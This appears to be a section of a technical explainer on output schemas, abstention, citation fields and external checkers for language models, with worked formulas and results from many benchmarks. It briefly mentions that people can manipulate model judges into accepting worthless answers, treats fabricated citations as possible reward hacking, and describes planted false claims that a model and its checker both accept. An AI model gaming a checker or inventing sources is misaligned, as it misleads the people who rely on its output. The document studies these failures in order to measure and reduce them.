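When one source lacks the answer, another may contain it, so missing information does not always call for an escape value. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when to answer and when to abstain, using 3,182 questions about products in livestreamed sales. The evidence can include images, video, speech and text. In one example, the video and product data are missing, but a photo clearly shows that a garment has long sleeves, so the model should answer. In another, a size chart gives a length of 52 cm, the product data gives 55 cm, and nothing settles the conflict, so the model should abstain.

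The output schema has fields for all of this. One records whether the evidence is complete, incomplete but sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. Others list the sources used, identify the two sources in conflict and record whether the model is abstaining. The models had to abstain on 668 questions and answer the other 2,514. The table shows results, in percent, for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Right option | Right evidence state | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should answer |
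|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.8 | 38.5 | 97.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.1 | 76.6 | 96.6 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6 | 44.4 | 91.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3 | 31.5 | 74.6 | 21.4 |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 65.5 | 23.3 | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 76.1 | 26.4 | 22.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.5 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 26.2 |

As in PhantomFill, the leading closed models usually abstained when the input held no answer, and the open models often didn't. Abstaining also withheld some supported answers, as the last column shows. GPT-5.5 abstained correctly about 648 times and unnecessarily about 407 times, so nearly two in five of its abstentions withheld an answer that the evidence supported. Qwen3-Omni-30B abstained slightly more often when it should have answered than when it should have abstained, so its abstentions carried almost no information about whether the evidence supported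 an answer.

Shan and colleagues take GPT-5.5's low score for the evidence state as a sign that a model can answer correctly while understanding the evidence poorly. The score may be low partly because the model confuses "complete" evidence with "incomplete but sufficient" evidence, two labels that both lead to the decision to answer. More than half of the questions (1,720) have incomplete but sufficient evidence. A model that labeled the evidence for all of these "complete" and made no other mistakes would score only 46 percent.

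### Leaving out invalid outputs

Shan and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which counts outputs that answer when they should abstain, cite an unavailable source or give a wrong value. They calculate it only from outputs that fit the schema. If a share v of outputs is valid and a share h of those contains an invention, the share of all outputs with an invention lies between

vh and vh + (1 − v)

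The lower figure is the rate if none of the invalid outputs contained an invention, and the upper figure is the rate if all of them did. The two differ little in EviBench. Even for TLive-Omni-9B, which had the lowest share of valid outputs among the four open models (96.8 percent), the rate of 21.5 percent becomes a range of 20.8 to 24.0 percent.

When many outputs are invalid, the score depends heavily on whether they are counted. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six models copy information from 35 PDF documents into JSON. Only 51 percent of the outputs were valid. In those, 72.9 percent of the fields were right, but counting every field in an invalid output as a failure lowers the figure to 4.6 percent. Much of the drop comes from seven financial filings with a 369-field schema, for which no model produced a valid output. Excluding those filings raises the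 lower figure to 28.0 percent.

Leaving out invalid outputs also changes which model looks best. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid outputs, 80.4 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. But GPT-5 produced only 13 valid outputs, ten of them for credit agreements, the easiest kind of document. Gemini produced 25 and got more fields right overall. Ferguson and colleagues warn that the valid outputs are a biased sample. Switching on the providers' constrained modes reduced the share of valid outputs to 37 percent, mainly because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés.

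Leaving out replies that broke the format can also make a careful model look worse. Claude Opus 4.8 invented something in about 7 of its 53 replies with required fields, or 13 percent. Without the 39 replies that broke the format, the rate would be about 7 of 14, or 50 percent. Reporting the number of invalid replies next to the invention rate avoids both distortions.

### Omission and invention

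An accuracy score also combines two errors with different consequences. A model can leave out the end date field when a contract gives the date, which loses true information, or invent a date when the contract gives none, which adds false information that later software will treat as real. ExtractBench distinguishes between fields that have a value, fields that contain null and fields that are absent from the output.

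OpenAI's constrained mode requires every field to appear, which rules out the third state, an omitted field. A null end date can then mean either that the contract has no end date or that the model failed to find it, and the only way to tell is to check the contract.

A score that counts only invented values would reward a model that returned null for every field. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian medical prescriptions, guards against this by measuring how often a model leaves absent fields blank, attempts fields that are present but hard to read, and attempts clear fields. Attempting few of the hard fields may be sensible caution, but only if the model attempts most of the clear ones.

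### Citation fields

A required citation field raises the same problem, because a claim with no source still needs an entry. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some of which had no correct citation. Asking for citations sharply increased the number of invented ones from models that had gone through post-training, the later training stages that teach a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. It didn't have this effect on the three base models, which hadn't gone through those stages. The test used no schema, but a required citation field is also a request for citations.

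A developer can rule out invented sources by limiting the field to a list of the documents in the prompt, but the list has to match each input. EviBench lets models choose from six source names on every question, including sources missing from that question, so a model can still cite a video it never received. Anthropic's *Citations* guide describes a built-in feature whose software guarantees that each citation points to a real passage in the supplied documents. The guide warns that asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations, and that the service does not guarantee one for every field.

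A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations with genuine identifiers in answers to biomedical research questions. A model judge rated 37.4 percent as fully supporting the claim, 46.7 percent as supporting part of it and 15.9 percent as pointing to the wrong paper. A list of permitted sources would exclude a wrong paper only if it wasn't on the list. EviBench's hallucination rate also doesn't fully cover citations to available but irrelevant sources.

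The schema also needs to allow an empty source list or a placeholder for missing evidence. Otherwise, when no source supports the claim, every valid output contains a bad citation. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) had two commercial models draft scientific text under pressure to cover topics for which they had no source. Without special rules, the models fabricated up to 25 percent of their citations and never flagged a gap. With rules that limited them to approved sources and told them to mark gaps, they fabricated none.

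### What a schema can fix and what takes training

A developer can let a model answer honestly by adding an escape value to every required field that has a fixed list of options, and Usman suggests a program that flags any such field without one. Separate values for missing and conflicting evidence also help, because missing evidence requires another search, while conflicting evidence requires someone to decide between the sources. These changes take little work, and the escape value reduced GPT-5.5's rate of invented answers from 100 percent to zero.

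Whether a model uses the escape value depends largely on its training. Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B on about 8,000 examples with the right decisions, which raised correct abstention from 22.6 to 83.2 percent and cut unnecessary abstention from 27.2 to 13.4 percent. A second stage used pairs of inputs with the same question but different evidence, and gave the most reward for getting both right. Correct abstention then rose to 89.1 percent, and unnecessary abstention fell to 11.2 percent. The training and test questions came from different sources but were built in the same way, so the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

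PhantomFill gives a reason to doubt that they would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in the required fields for 90 percent of the posts but refused on every one of the 20 tickets. Usman suggests that training may teach models to treat inventing one customer's words as more harmful than describing a crowd. The ticket form also asked for a word-for-word quote, which may have made it easier to notice that the input held no answer. Either way, a company that tested Sonnet only on tickets would not have found the problem with posts.

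Training can also leave a model too cautious. After both stages, the smaller TLive-Omni-4B abstained on 98.8 percent of the questions where it should have, but also on 27.3 percent of the answerable ones, up from 23.0 percent before training. A shop using that model would avoid most invented product details, but its staff would have to handle more than a quarter of the answerable questions.

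## What an external checker adds, and when it fails

The shop could let its model answer every question, instead of training it to abstain, and test each answer before a customer sees it. If the model writes that a garment is 52 cm long, an external verifier, or checker, can look up the length in the product database and block the answer if the two disagree. This helps only if the checker blocks most wrong answers and few right ones, and the checker can't catch an error that is also in the database.

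### What a pass establishes

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that run a program | The program gave the expected output on those tests | Its output on other inputs |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The match between that statement and the question |
| Rules that compare fields with a database | The fields match the records | The records, and any text outside the fields |
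| Search-based fact-checker | The pages it found seem to support the claim | The pages, or the checker's reading of them |
| Second model | That model judged the answer to be right | Anything the second model doesn't know or overlooks |

Tests catch many faulty programs but rarely all of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models in training. In one study, giving the HumanEval programming benchmark 80 times as many tests lowered models' scores by as much as 19 to 29 percent. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were actually wrong. The survey also reports that people can manipulate some model judges into accepting worthless answers.

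### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Before a proof checker such as Lean can test an answer, a person or a model has to translate the question into its formal language. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement. But the English question isn't part of Lean's input, so Lean can't detect a mistranslation.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses as an example the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful translation into Lean requires the set to be non-empty and concludes that some point x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the translation leaves out "non-empty", the statement is false, because an empty set contains no such x, and any attempt to prove it will fail. If the translation instead reverses the order of the quantifiers, it says "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true,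 since x can be y itself, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with maxima. According to the paper, errors that leave a statement provable are the most likely to occur in practice.

A checker can also translate each step of a model's reasoning into a formal statement. *FaithformBench* (2026) names three ways the translation can go wrong. In error induction, a valid step becomes a false statement, so the checker rejects good reasoning. In silent correction, an invalid step becomes a true statement, so the checker accepts bad reasoning. Semantic drift covers any other change in meaning.

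In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often mistranslation happens, using 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2 as well formed, but two model judges accepted only 57.7 percent of all the translations as faithful. Human reviewers read the 67 translations that passed Lean but not the judges, and found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce many more well-formed translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the judges. Revising a translation until Lean accepts it can evidently change what it states.

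This problem is much smaller with newer models. As judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83 percent of the single-attempt translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5. A further review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 that GPT-5.2 rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 did much of that review, so it was partly judging its own work, although its verdicts on older systems' translations had matched those of human reviewers well.

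Small models still have trouble translating questions accurately, especially harder ones. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model translated puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and a program tested proposed solutions against the translation. The program could read more than 92 percent of the translations at every puzzle size, but with five people in the puzzle, only 45 percent of the translations matched the puzzle exactly. Using the program to choose among answers improved results by 16 points on these puzzles, compared with 27 to 37 points on smaller ones.

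### How accurate the accepted answers are

Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, s the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all answers, as are right and accepted, and (1 − a)f are wrong and accepted. Therefore

accuracy among accepted answers = as / [as + (1 − a)f]

The table applies this to a checker that accepts 95 percent of right answers. In the second row, a distribution shift makes the model less accurate. In the third, the shift also makes its errors harder to spot.

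| Situation | a | f | Accepted answers that are right | Answers rejected | Right answers rejected, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 95% | 20% | 4% |
| Model less accurate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 83% | 42.5% | 2.5% |
| Checker also worse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66% | 27.5% | 2.5% |

The checker is equally good in the first two rows, but it lets more errors through in the second because it receives more of them. From the second row to the third, the answers get worse while the rejection rate falls, so a team that tracked only rejections might think the system had improved.

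The ratio of right to wrong answers shows what the checker contributes. It is a/(1 − a) before checking and

[a/(1 − a)] × (s/f)

afterwards. The checker multiplies the ratio by s/f, which is 4.75 in the first two rows and 1.9 in the third. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, it adds nothing, however many it rejects.

Values like those in the third row occur in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed eight model judges' verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1 percent of the right answers and 50.7 percent of the wrong ones. Rule-based programs make different mistakes. One cited by Gupta and Joshi accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 but rejected 10.4 percent of the right ones. It needs the correct answer in advance, so it is useful for scoring and training but not for answering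 a customer.

The value of f also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests rose from 1.5 percent for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. For judges that read the reasoning, *Variation in Verification* (2025) offers the explanation that weaker models make more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model's accepted answers can still be more accurate, because it makes fewer mistakes. With a = 0.9, s = 1 and f = 0.31, the formula gives 97 percent. But a company that upgrades its model has to measure f again.

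Statistical guarantees have the same limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a standard method for bounding the error rate among accepted answers works only for new cases from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### Rejecting, repairing and choosing

A system can use a verdict to withhold an answer, to have the model repair it, or to choose among several candidates.

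Withholding answers raises accuracy among the rest but can't produce new right answers. Iyengar reports that an agent fixed 32.5 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, in one attempt. After a model judge filtered the fixes, the share of bugs with a correct fix fell to 25.1 percent because the judge also rejected some good ones. Filtering is worthwhile only if a bad fix is worse than no fix.

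A checker can also reject answers indiscriminately even when most of the answers it accepts are right. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model challenges another's answer to a graduate-level science question, and the system accepts the answer if it survives without revision. Accepted answers were right 84 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. With Gemini Flash-Lite as the challenger, 97.3 percent of accepted answers were right, but so were 90.7 percent of the answers the system held back.

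If the model can try again, a rejection costs less. Let A = as + (1 − a)f be the chance that one attempt passes. If the system makes N attempts and picks at random among those that pass, the chance that it submits a right answer is

(as/A) × [1 − (1 − A)^N]

With a = 0.5, s = 0.95 and f = 0.2, the chance of ending with a correct, accepted answer is 47.5 percent with one attempt and 68 percent with up to two. As the number of attempts increases, it approaches 83 percent, the accuracy among accepted answers.

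That calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always answers half the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong, giving a different wrong answer each time. If it keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, it will eventually have a wrong answer accepted for every question in the second half, so final accuracy is 50 percent. With one attempt per question, 83 percent of accepted answers would have been right. Real models are somewhere in between. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B's average success rate on a sample of 128 MATH problems was 27 percent, but that it almost never solved 44 of them. A limit on attempts matters most for questions the model almost never gets right.

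Candidates can also come from different models. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) used six small open models to extract camera details, such as the lens and shutter speed, from photo descriptions into JSON. A small trained checker estimated whether each field was right, and the system then kept the best model's value, replaced it with another model's, or left the field empty. This raised the F1 score from 0.745 to 0.890, with 8.7 percent of fields left empty. When Kotte trained the checker on only four of the six models, the system still scored at least 0.874. All the quantitative tests used camera data, so other subjects may need new thresholds.

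In repair, the model receives the checker's objections and is asked for another version. The checker's standards can change during this process. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that the false-alarm rates of two Qwen3.6 models fell by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points when the prompt contained an earlier round of checking and repair. Ministral-3-14B showed no clear change. Values of s and f measured on first drafts may therefore not hold for repaired drafts.

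### Claims checked against structured data

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested both filtering and repair on explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program picks one to three cards for a household, and a language model explains the choice. The model also lists its claims in a schema, with the records, names and numbers that each one uses. VerityGate accepts a claim if it passes four rules:

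1. Every cited record exists.
2. Every name appears on a list taken from the program's output.
3. Every number matches one in that output, character for character.
4. The claim cites the right type of record, so a claim that a card justifies its fee has to cite the fee calculation.

The user sees only the claims that pass the check. In the repair condition, the model first receives the error messages and rewrites its claims once. The table covers 150 explanations from each model.

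| Model | Claims passing, no repair | After one repair | Passing claims per explanation, no repair | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

For Llama and Claude, repair slightly raised the share of claims that passed but left users with fewer passing claims, because the models dropped claims instead of correcting them. A second repair did not clearly help Claude.

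The low pass rates don't mean that most of the claims were false. After repair, at least 97 percent of each model's failed claims broke the fourth rule, often by citing a real record of the wrong type. Some failures involving numbers were trivial, such as writing 2400.0 where the data had 2400.00. When three people reviewed a small sample chosen to test the first three rules, their majority verdict matched the program's on only half of the 24 claims compared.

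A claim can also pass VerityGate's four rules when it shouldn't. All three reviewers rejected one claim that had passed because its lists of names and numbers were empty, so the program had nothing to check. The rules don't require a number to belong to the name beside it, so a claim that gives one card's fee to another could pass all four. Gupta tested VerityGate only on credit cards and did not test it against attacks.

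### Checks that a model writes

Rules like these take time to write for each task. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has language models write them. The model receives a description of the task and a set of answers labelled right or wrong, and writes several small sets of Python functions that each return true or false. A program runs these on the labelled answers. The model then reviews cases where a set accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one, and revises the functions. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the best-performing set. The sets it kept had between one and six functions.

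The revisions improved most sets considerably. On ComplexFuncBench, which tests sequences of function calls, GPT-5.4's checks predicted which answers were right with an F1 score of 85.1 after revision, up from 30.1.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then gave the best checks to GPT-4.1 as tools and told it to test a draft before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7 to 51.7 percent on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The gains were smaller on the other tests, at 6.6 points on AIME (two problems in every 30), 3.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and only the version with tools was told to write a draft first, so some of the improvement may come from drafting rather than from the checks.

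The checks did not always work on another model's answers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call this their out-of-distribution test, though only the answering model changed and the questions came from the same benchmarks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered instead of GPT-4.1, the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on IFBench fell only from 81.5 to 79.5, but the score for GPT-5.4's checks on ComplexFuncBench fell from 85.1 to 49.7. The first drafts from four of the five models that wrote checks also scored exactly 49.7 on those ComplexFuncBench answers, as they would if each draft accepted every answer.

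### Changed numbers, prompts and subjects

Checkers are also sensitive to changes in the claims they check. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models real claims containing numbers, along with evidence, and asked whether each claim was true. They then altered the numbers. Some edits kept a true claim true, such as replacing "25 percent" with "between 20 and 30 percent". Others made it false, such as inserting a random number of the same length. The table shows results, in percent, for four models, since superseded, that were given no worked examples in the prompt.

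| Model | Accepted true claims | Accepted true claims with a range | Rejected random numbers | Rejected negative numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 89.2 | 33.3 |
| o3 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 82.7 | 43.9 | 96.7 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3 | 70.2 | 91.1 | 62.8 |

The first two columns give s, and 100 minus each of the last two gives f. GPT-5's s/f was about 7 for random numbers but only 1.1 for negative ones, so a pass from GPT-5 was almost no evidence that the sign was right. Gemini's main problem was a low s, because it rejected most true claims that used a range.

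The negative-number result is less certain than the others. It comes from only 51 claims, and many models dismissed the minus sign as a typo, which is sometimes reasonable. Aarnes and Setty also replaced digits with "#" and counted the resulting claims as false. No model in the table rejected more than 26 percent of these, but a claim with a missing number is incomplete rather than false, so this edit is a poor test of fact-checking.

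Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt made models reject more claims, both true and false. Qwen3-32B with reasoning rejected 74 percent of negative numbers, up from 34 percent, but its acceptance of unaltered true claims fell from 86 to 71 percent.

A checker's performance can also depend on the instructions it is given. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, trained models to compare an answer with a known correct one. The training data included instructions that another model had reworded and restructured, formulas in several equivalent notations, and examples based on common judging errors. With unfamiliar instructions from another benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell only from 89.7 to 86.8 percent, while two rival checkers stopped following the instructions altogether. Its F1 score fell more, from 81.1 to 74.3. The F1 score of DeepSeek-V3,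 a general model without this training, fell only from 62.2 to 60.9. The training therefore produced a better checker, but its F1 score was more sensitive to the change in instructions than DeepSeek-V3's.

Even simple checking programs can become less reliable when the subject changes. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers accepted 86 to 93 percent of right answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 percent in general science, where a right answer can take many more forms.

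The performance of model-based claim checkers also varies widely between subjects. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), GPT-4o's score ranged from 71.4 to 96.6 across eleven datasets. As with the medical exams, differences in difficulty may explain some of this range, but an average score is still a poor guide to how well a checker will do in a particular use. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found that several methods did well on specific datasets but did not generalize to other kinds of false claim.

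Training on one subject can still help on others. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter checker beat GPT-4o and a specialist checker on five test sets from domains absent from its training. This result doesn't show whether the checker did as well in those domains as in the ones it was trained on.

### When the model and the checker fail together

If the nurse's assistant takes a wrong dose from the altered guideline, a checker that reads the same file will accept it. For such errors, f is close to 1, whatever it was in earlier tests. The first row of the earlier table has a = 0.8, s = 0.95 and f = 0.2. If half of the wrong answers in that case come from a bad file and always pass, f averages 0.6, and accuracy among accepted answers falls from 95 to 86 percent.

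A checker that searches the web could find the same false page as the model, or others that copied it, so it may not be an independent check. Whether its sources got their information separately matters more than how many it finds.

Asking a model to verify what it reads may not help either. *FutureBench* (2026) gave models true or false passages about events and, in a condition called Verify, asked them to check the passage. Models in this condition sometimes replaced a correct answer with the planted claim when the passage was false, and sometimes withheld a correct answer when it was true. Both errors occurred on 195 of the 877 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly with both passages in the baseline condition, and on 186 of 958 for GPT-5.1.

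A second model can miss the same errors as the first even if they read none of the same documents. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models check their own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated models on nine benchmarks. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Checking across model families generally helped most, and self-checking helped least. This may be partly because some reasoning models already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a second check to add. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs.

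*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, and each was more likely to accept its own. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how hard the errors were to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worst at finding errors in its own solutions.

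Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If two judges each accept 20 percent of wrong answers independently, both will accept only 4 percent, but if they make identical mistakes, both will accept 20 percent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of k:

k_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

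A majority vote can make wrong answers slightly more likely to pass. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, so s/f, the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer acceptance, fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, voting lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and made checking more useful. Voting works when most judges reject most wrong answers, and a team can find out whether its judges do so only by testing them on answers already labeled right or wrong.

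### Whether checking is easier than answering

People often justify a checker by arguing that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. This is true of Sudoku, where solving a large puzzle may require trying many combinations, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits. A short program can do that check perfectly, so there is no reason to ask a model to do it.

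Lu and colleagues found that checking by models gave the largest gains on Sudoku, a similar logic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, and smaller gains on general knowledge, science questions and matrix multiplication. A matrix product can be checked with far less work than repeating the whole calculation, although Lu and colleagues state that there is no shortcut. The method is to multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector, and a few repetitions will expose almost any wrong product. How easy an answer is to check can therefore depend on whether the checker knows a good method.

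No such shortcut exists for recalling facts. A model that hasn't learned when Tesla moved to Prague is no better at judging the answer "1880" than at producing it. *Trust but Verify* similarly notes that a checker can find an invalid step in an argument without expertise but needs its own knowledge to challenge a false fact.

Without sources, fact-checking models can avoid mistakes only by giving no verdict on some claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) had five models, all now old, judge 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73.3 percent, but it gave no verdict on 43.0 percent of the claims. The accuracy figure can only cover the rest, so GPT-4o correctly judged roughly 42 percent of all claims. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate, at 63.8 percent, but gave a verdict far more often. It correctly judged about 57 percent of all claims and misjudged about twice as many as GPT-4o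 did.

A checker with a trusted source can read the relevant facts instead of recalling them, which is usually easier. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that fact-checking with outside information made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones on factual questions, because it supplied evidence that the model could not produce itself. But *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) found that adding external knowledge did not improve the open models it tested, and *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy depended on how the evidence was arranged in the prompt.

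Some models also judge claims partly from memory even when they have a source. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed the evidence in stages to see whether verdicts changed. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were among the more accurate checkers at first but were much less sensitive to the evidence than some less accurate ones. A method trained on general claims kept its accuracy and its dependence on evidence when tested on claims about science, climate and COVID-19.

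A program can easily check that an answer to the nurse's question matches the guideline if the dose is in a known field. Checking the guideline itself requires a record the intruder could not have changed, such as a signed copy held by the pharmacy.

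## How to compare the three set-ups fairly

Building a schema or adding a checker costs money, so a hospital will want evidence that either one makes its assistant more robust than plain prompting does. The same results can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the hospital measures robustness and what else differs between the set-ups.

### Points lost and errors multiplied

Suppose altered questions lower system A's accuracy from 95 to 90 percent and system B's from 60 to 52 percent.

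| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on altered questions | 90% | 52% |
| Points lost | 5 | 8 |
| Net share of right answers lost | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| Errors, compared with before | 2 times as many | 1.2 times as many |

A loses fewer points than B, but its errors double, while B's rise by a fifth. Someone choosing between the two for altered questions needs only the first row, which favours A. The points lost amount to 500 extra mistakes in every 10,000 questions for A and 800 for B. The last row matters to whoever corrects the mistakes. A team with just enough staff to correct A's original 500 errors would have to double in size, while B's team, which already handles 4,000, would need a fifth more people.

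Both the drop in accuracy and the factor by which errors increase can make a weak system look robust. A weak system has few right answers to lose, and it already makes so many errors that their number can't increase by a large factor. Readers can calculate either measure when a study publishes accuracy before and after the change.

### Better everywhere or less affected

A set-up can beat plain prompting on every kind of question without being any more robust. To separate the two, subtract plain prompting's change in accuracy from the other set-up's change. Statisticians call the result a difference in differences:

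DiD = (S_altered − S_clean) − (P_altered − P_clean)

S is accuracy with the schema or checker, and P is accuracy with plain prompting. A positive result means that the set-up loses less than plain prompting does. Here is an invented example:

| Set-up | Clean | Altered | Change | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 80% | 70% | −10 | |
| Schema | 74% | 68% | −6 | +4 |
| Checker | 88% | 78% | −10 | 0 |

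The checker is the most accurate set-up on both clean and altered questions, although it loses exactly as much accuracy as plain prompting when questions are altered. The schema loses less but is the least accurate on both. It would overtake plain prompting only if the inputs got much worse. If every loss doubled, for example, the schema would score 62 percent and plain prompting 60. Accuracy on the questions a system will receive should therefore decide which set-up to use. The DiD shows whether a set-up reduces the harm from the alterations.

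Nguyen and colleagues' last-letter task shows that a set-up can help across conditions without adding robustness. The mask helped about as much with eight names as with four, for a DiD of about −1.

The DiD also depends on the scale. In the invented example, the checker and plain prompting both lose 10 points, but the checker's error rate grows by a factor of 1.8 (from 12 to 22 percent), while plain prompting's grows by a factor of 1.5.

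### What to hold equal

| Hold equal | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model and version | A stronger model may explain the gain |
| Questions and edits | One set-up may get easier questions |
| Reasoning allowance | A schema may leave no space for the steps that free text allows |
| Number of calls and tokens | Extra attempts can raise accuracy by themselves |
| Scoring rule | A strict rule may reject right answers in one set-up only |
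| Abstentions | A set-up that declines hard questions may look more accurate |
| Unreadable outputs | Leaving them out may remove different questions from each set-up |

Differences in scoring rules explained much of the dispute over how much format requirements reduce performance, and the same problem affects other comparisons. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON in their replies, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. A rule that accepts only JSON would therefore fail most of these models, while one that allows extra text would pass them. Valid format and correct content also need separate scores. In one test in *The Constraint Tax*, every output fitted the schema with and without constrained decoding, but the share that worked when executed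 was 43.5 percentage points lower with constrained decoding.

Unreadable replies are most misleading when their number differs between conditions. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded chatbot answers, and software could read between 32 and 72 percent of its ratings, depending on the prompt. The experimenters left those results out of their later analysis.

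Smaller gaps in the number of valid replies can matter too. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models that apply fixed rules to loans, medical triage and grade appeals. Mistral-7B's approval rate seemed to be 2.6 percentage points lower after an emotional story than after a neutral passage. But of the 1,080 replies to each version, 1,009 were valid for the emotional one and only 946 for the neutral one. Chun and Elkins calculate that the 63 extra missing replies in the neutral set could shift the result by up to 5.8 points, so the apparent effect may not be real.

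Comparing set-ups that abstain at different rates requires a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose one set-up answers 80 percent of questions correctly and 20 percent incorrectly, while another answers 70 percent correctly, 5 percent incorrectly and abstains on the rest. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, their scores are 80 − 20c and 70 − 5c. The second set-up scores higher when c is above about 0.67.

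### Retries and equal compute

A checker that sends answers back for another attempt uses more computation than a single plain answer. With plain prompting, the model could use the same computation to answer the question several times and keep the most common answer. A checker with retries should therefore have to beat a majority vote that uses the same total number of tokens.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. One of the methods tested, best-of-N, draws eight answers and asks the model to pick the best. On MATH-500, the largest model scored 71.3 percent with best-of-N, compared with 67.9 percent for a single random answer and 73.7 percent for a vote that used the same number of tokens as best-of-N. Comparing best-of-N only with the single answer would have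 made checking look helpful. Across 36 comparisons between various methods and a vote using the same number of tokens, the method did significantly better in none and significantly worse in ten, all of which involved the model judging or rewriting its own output.

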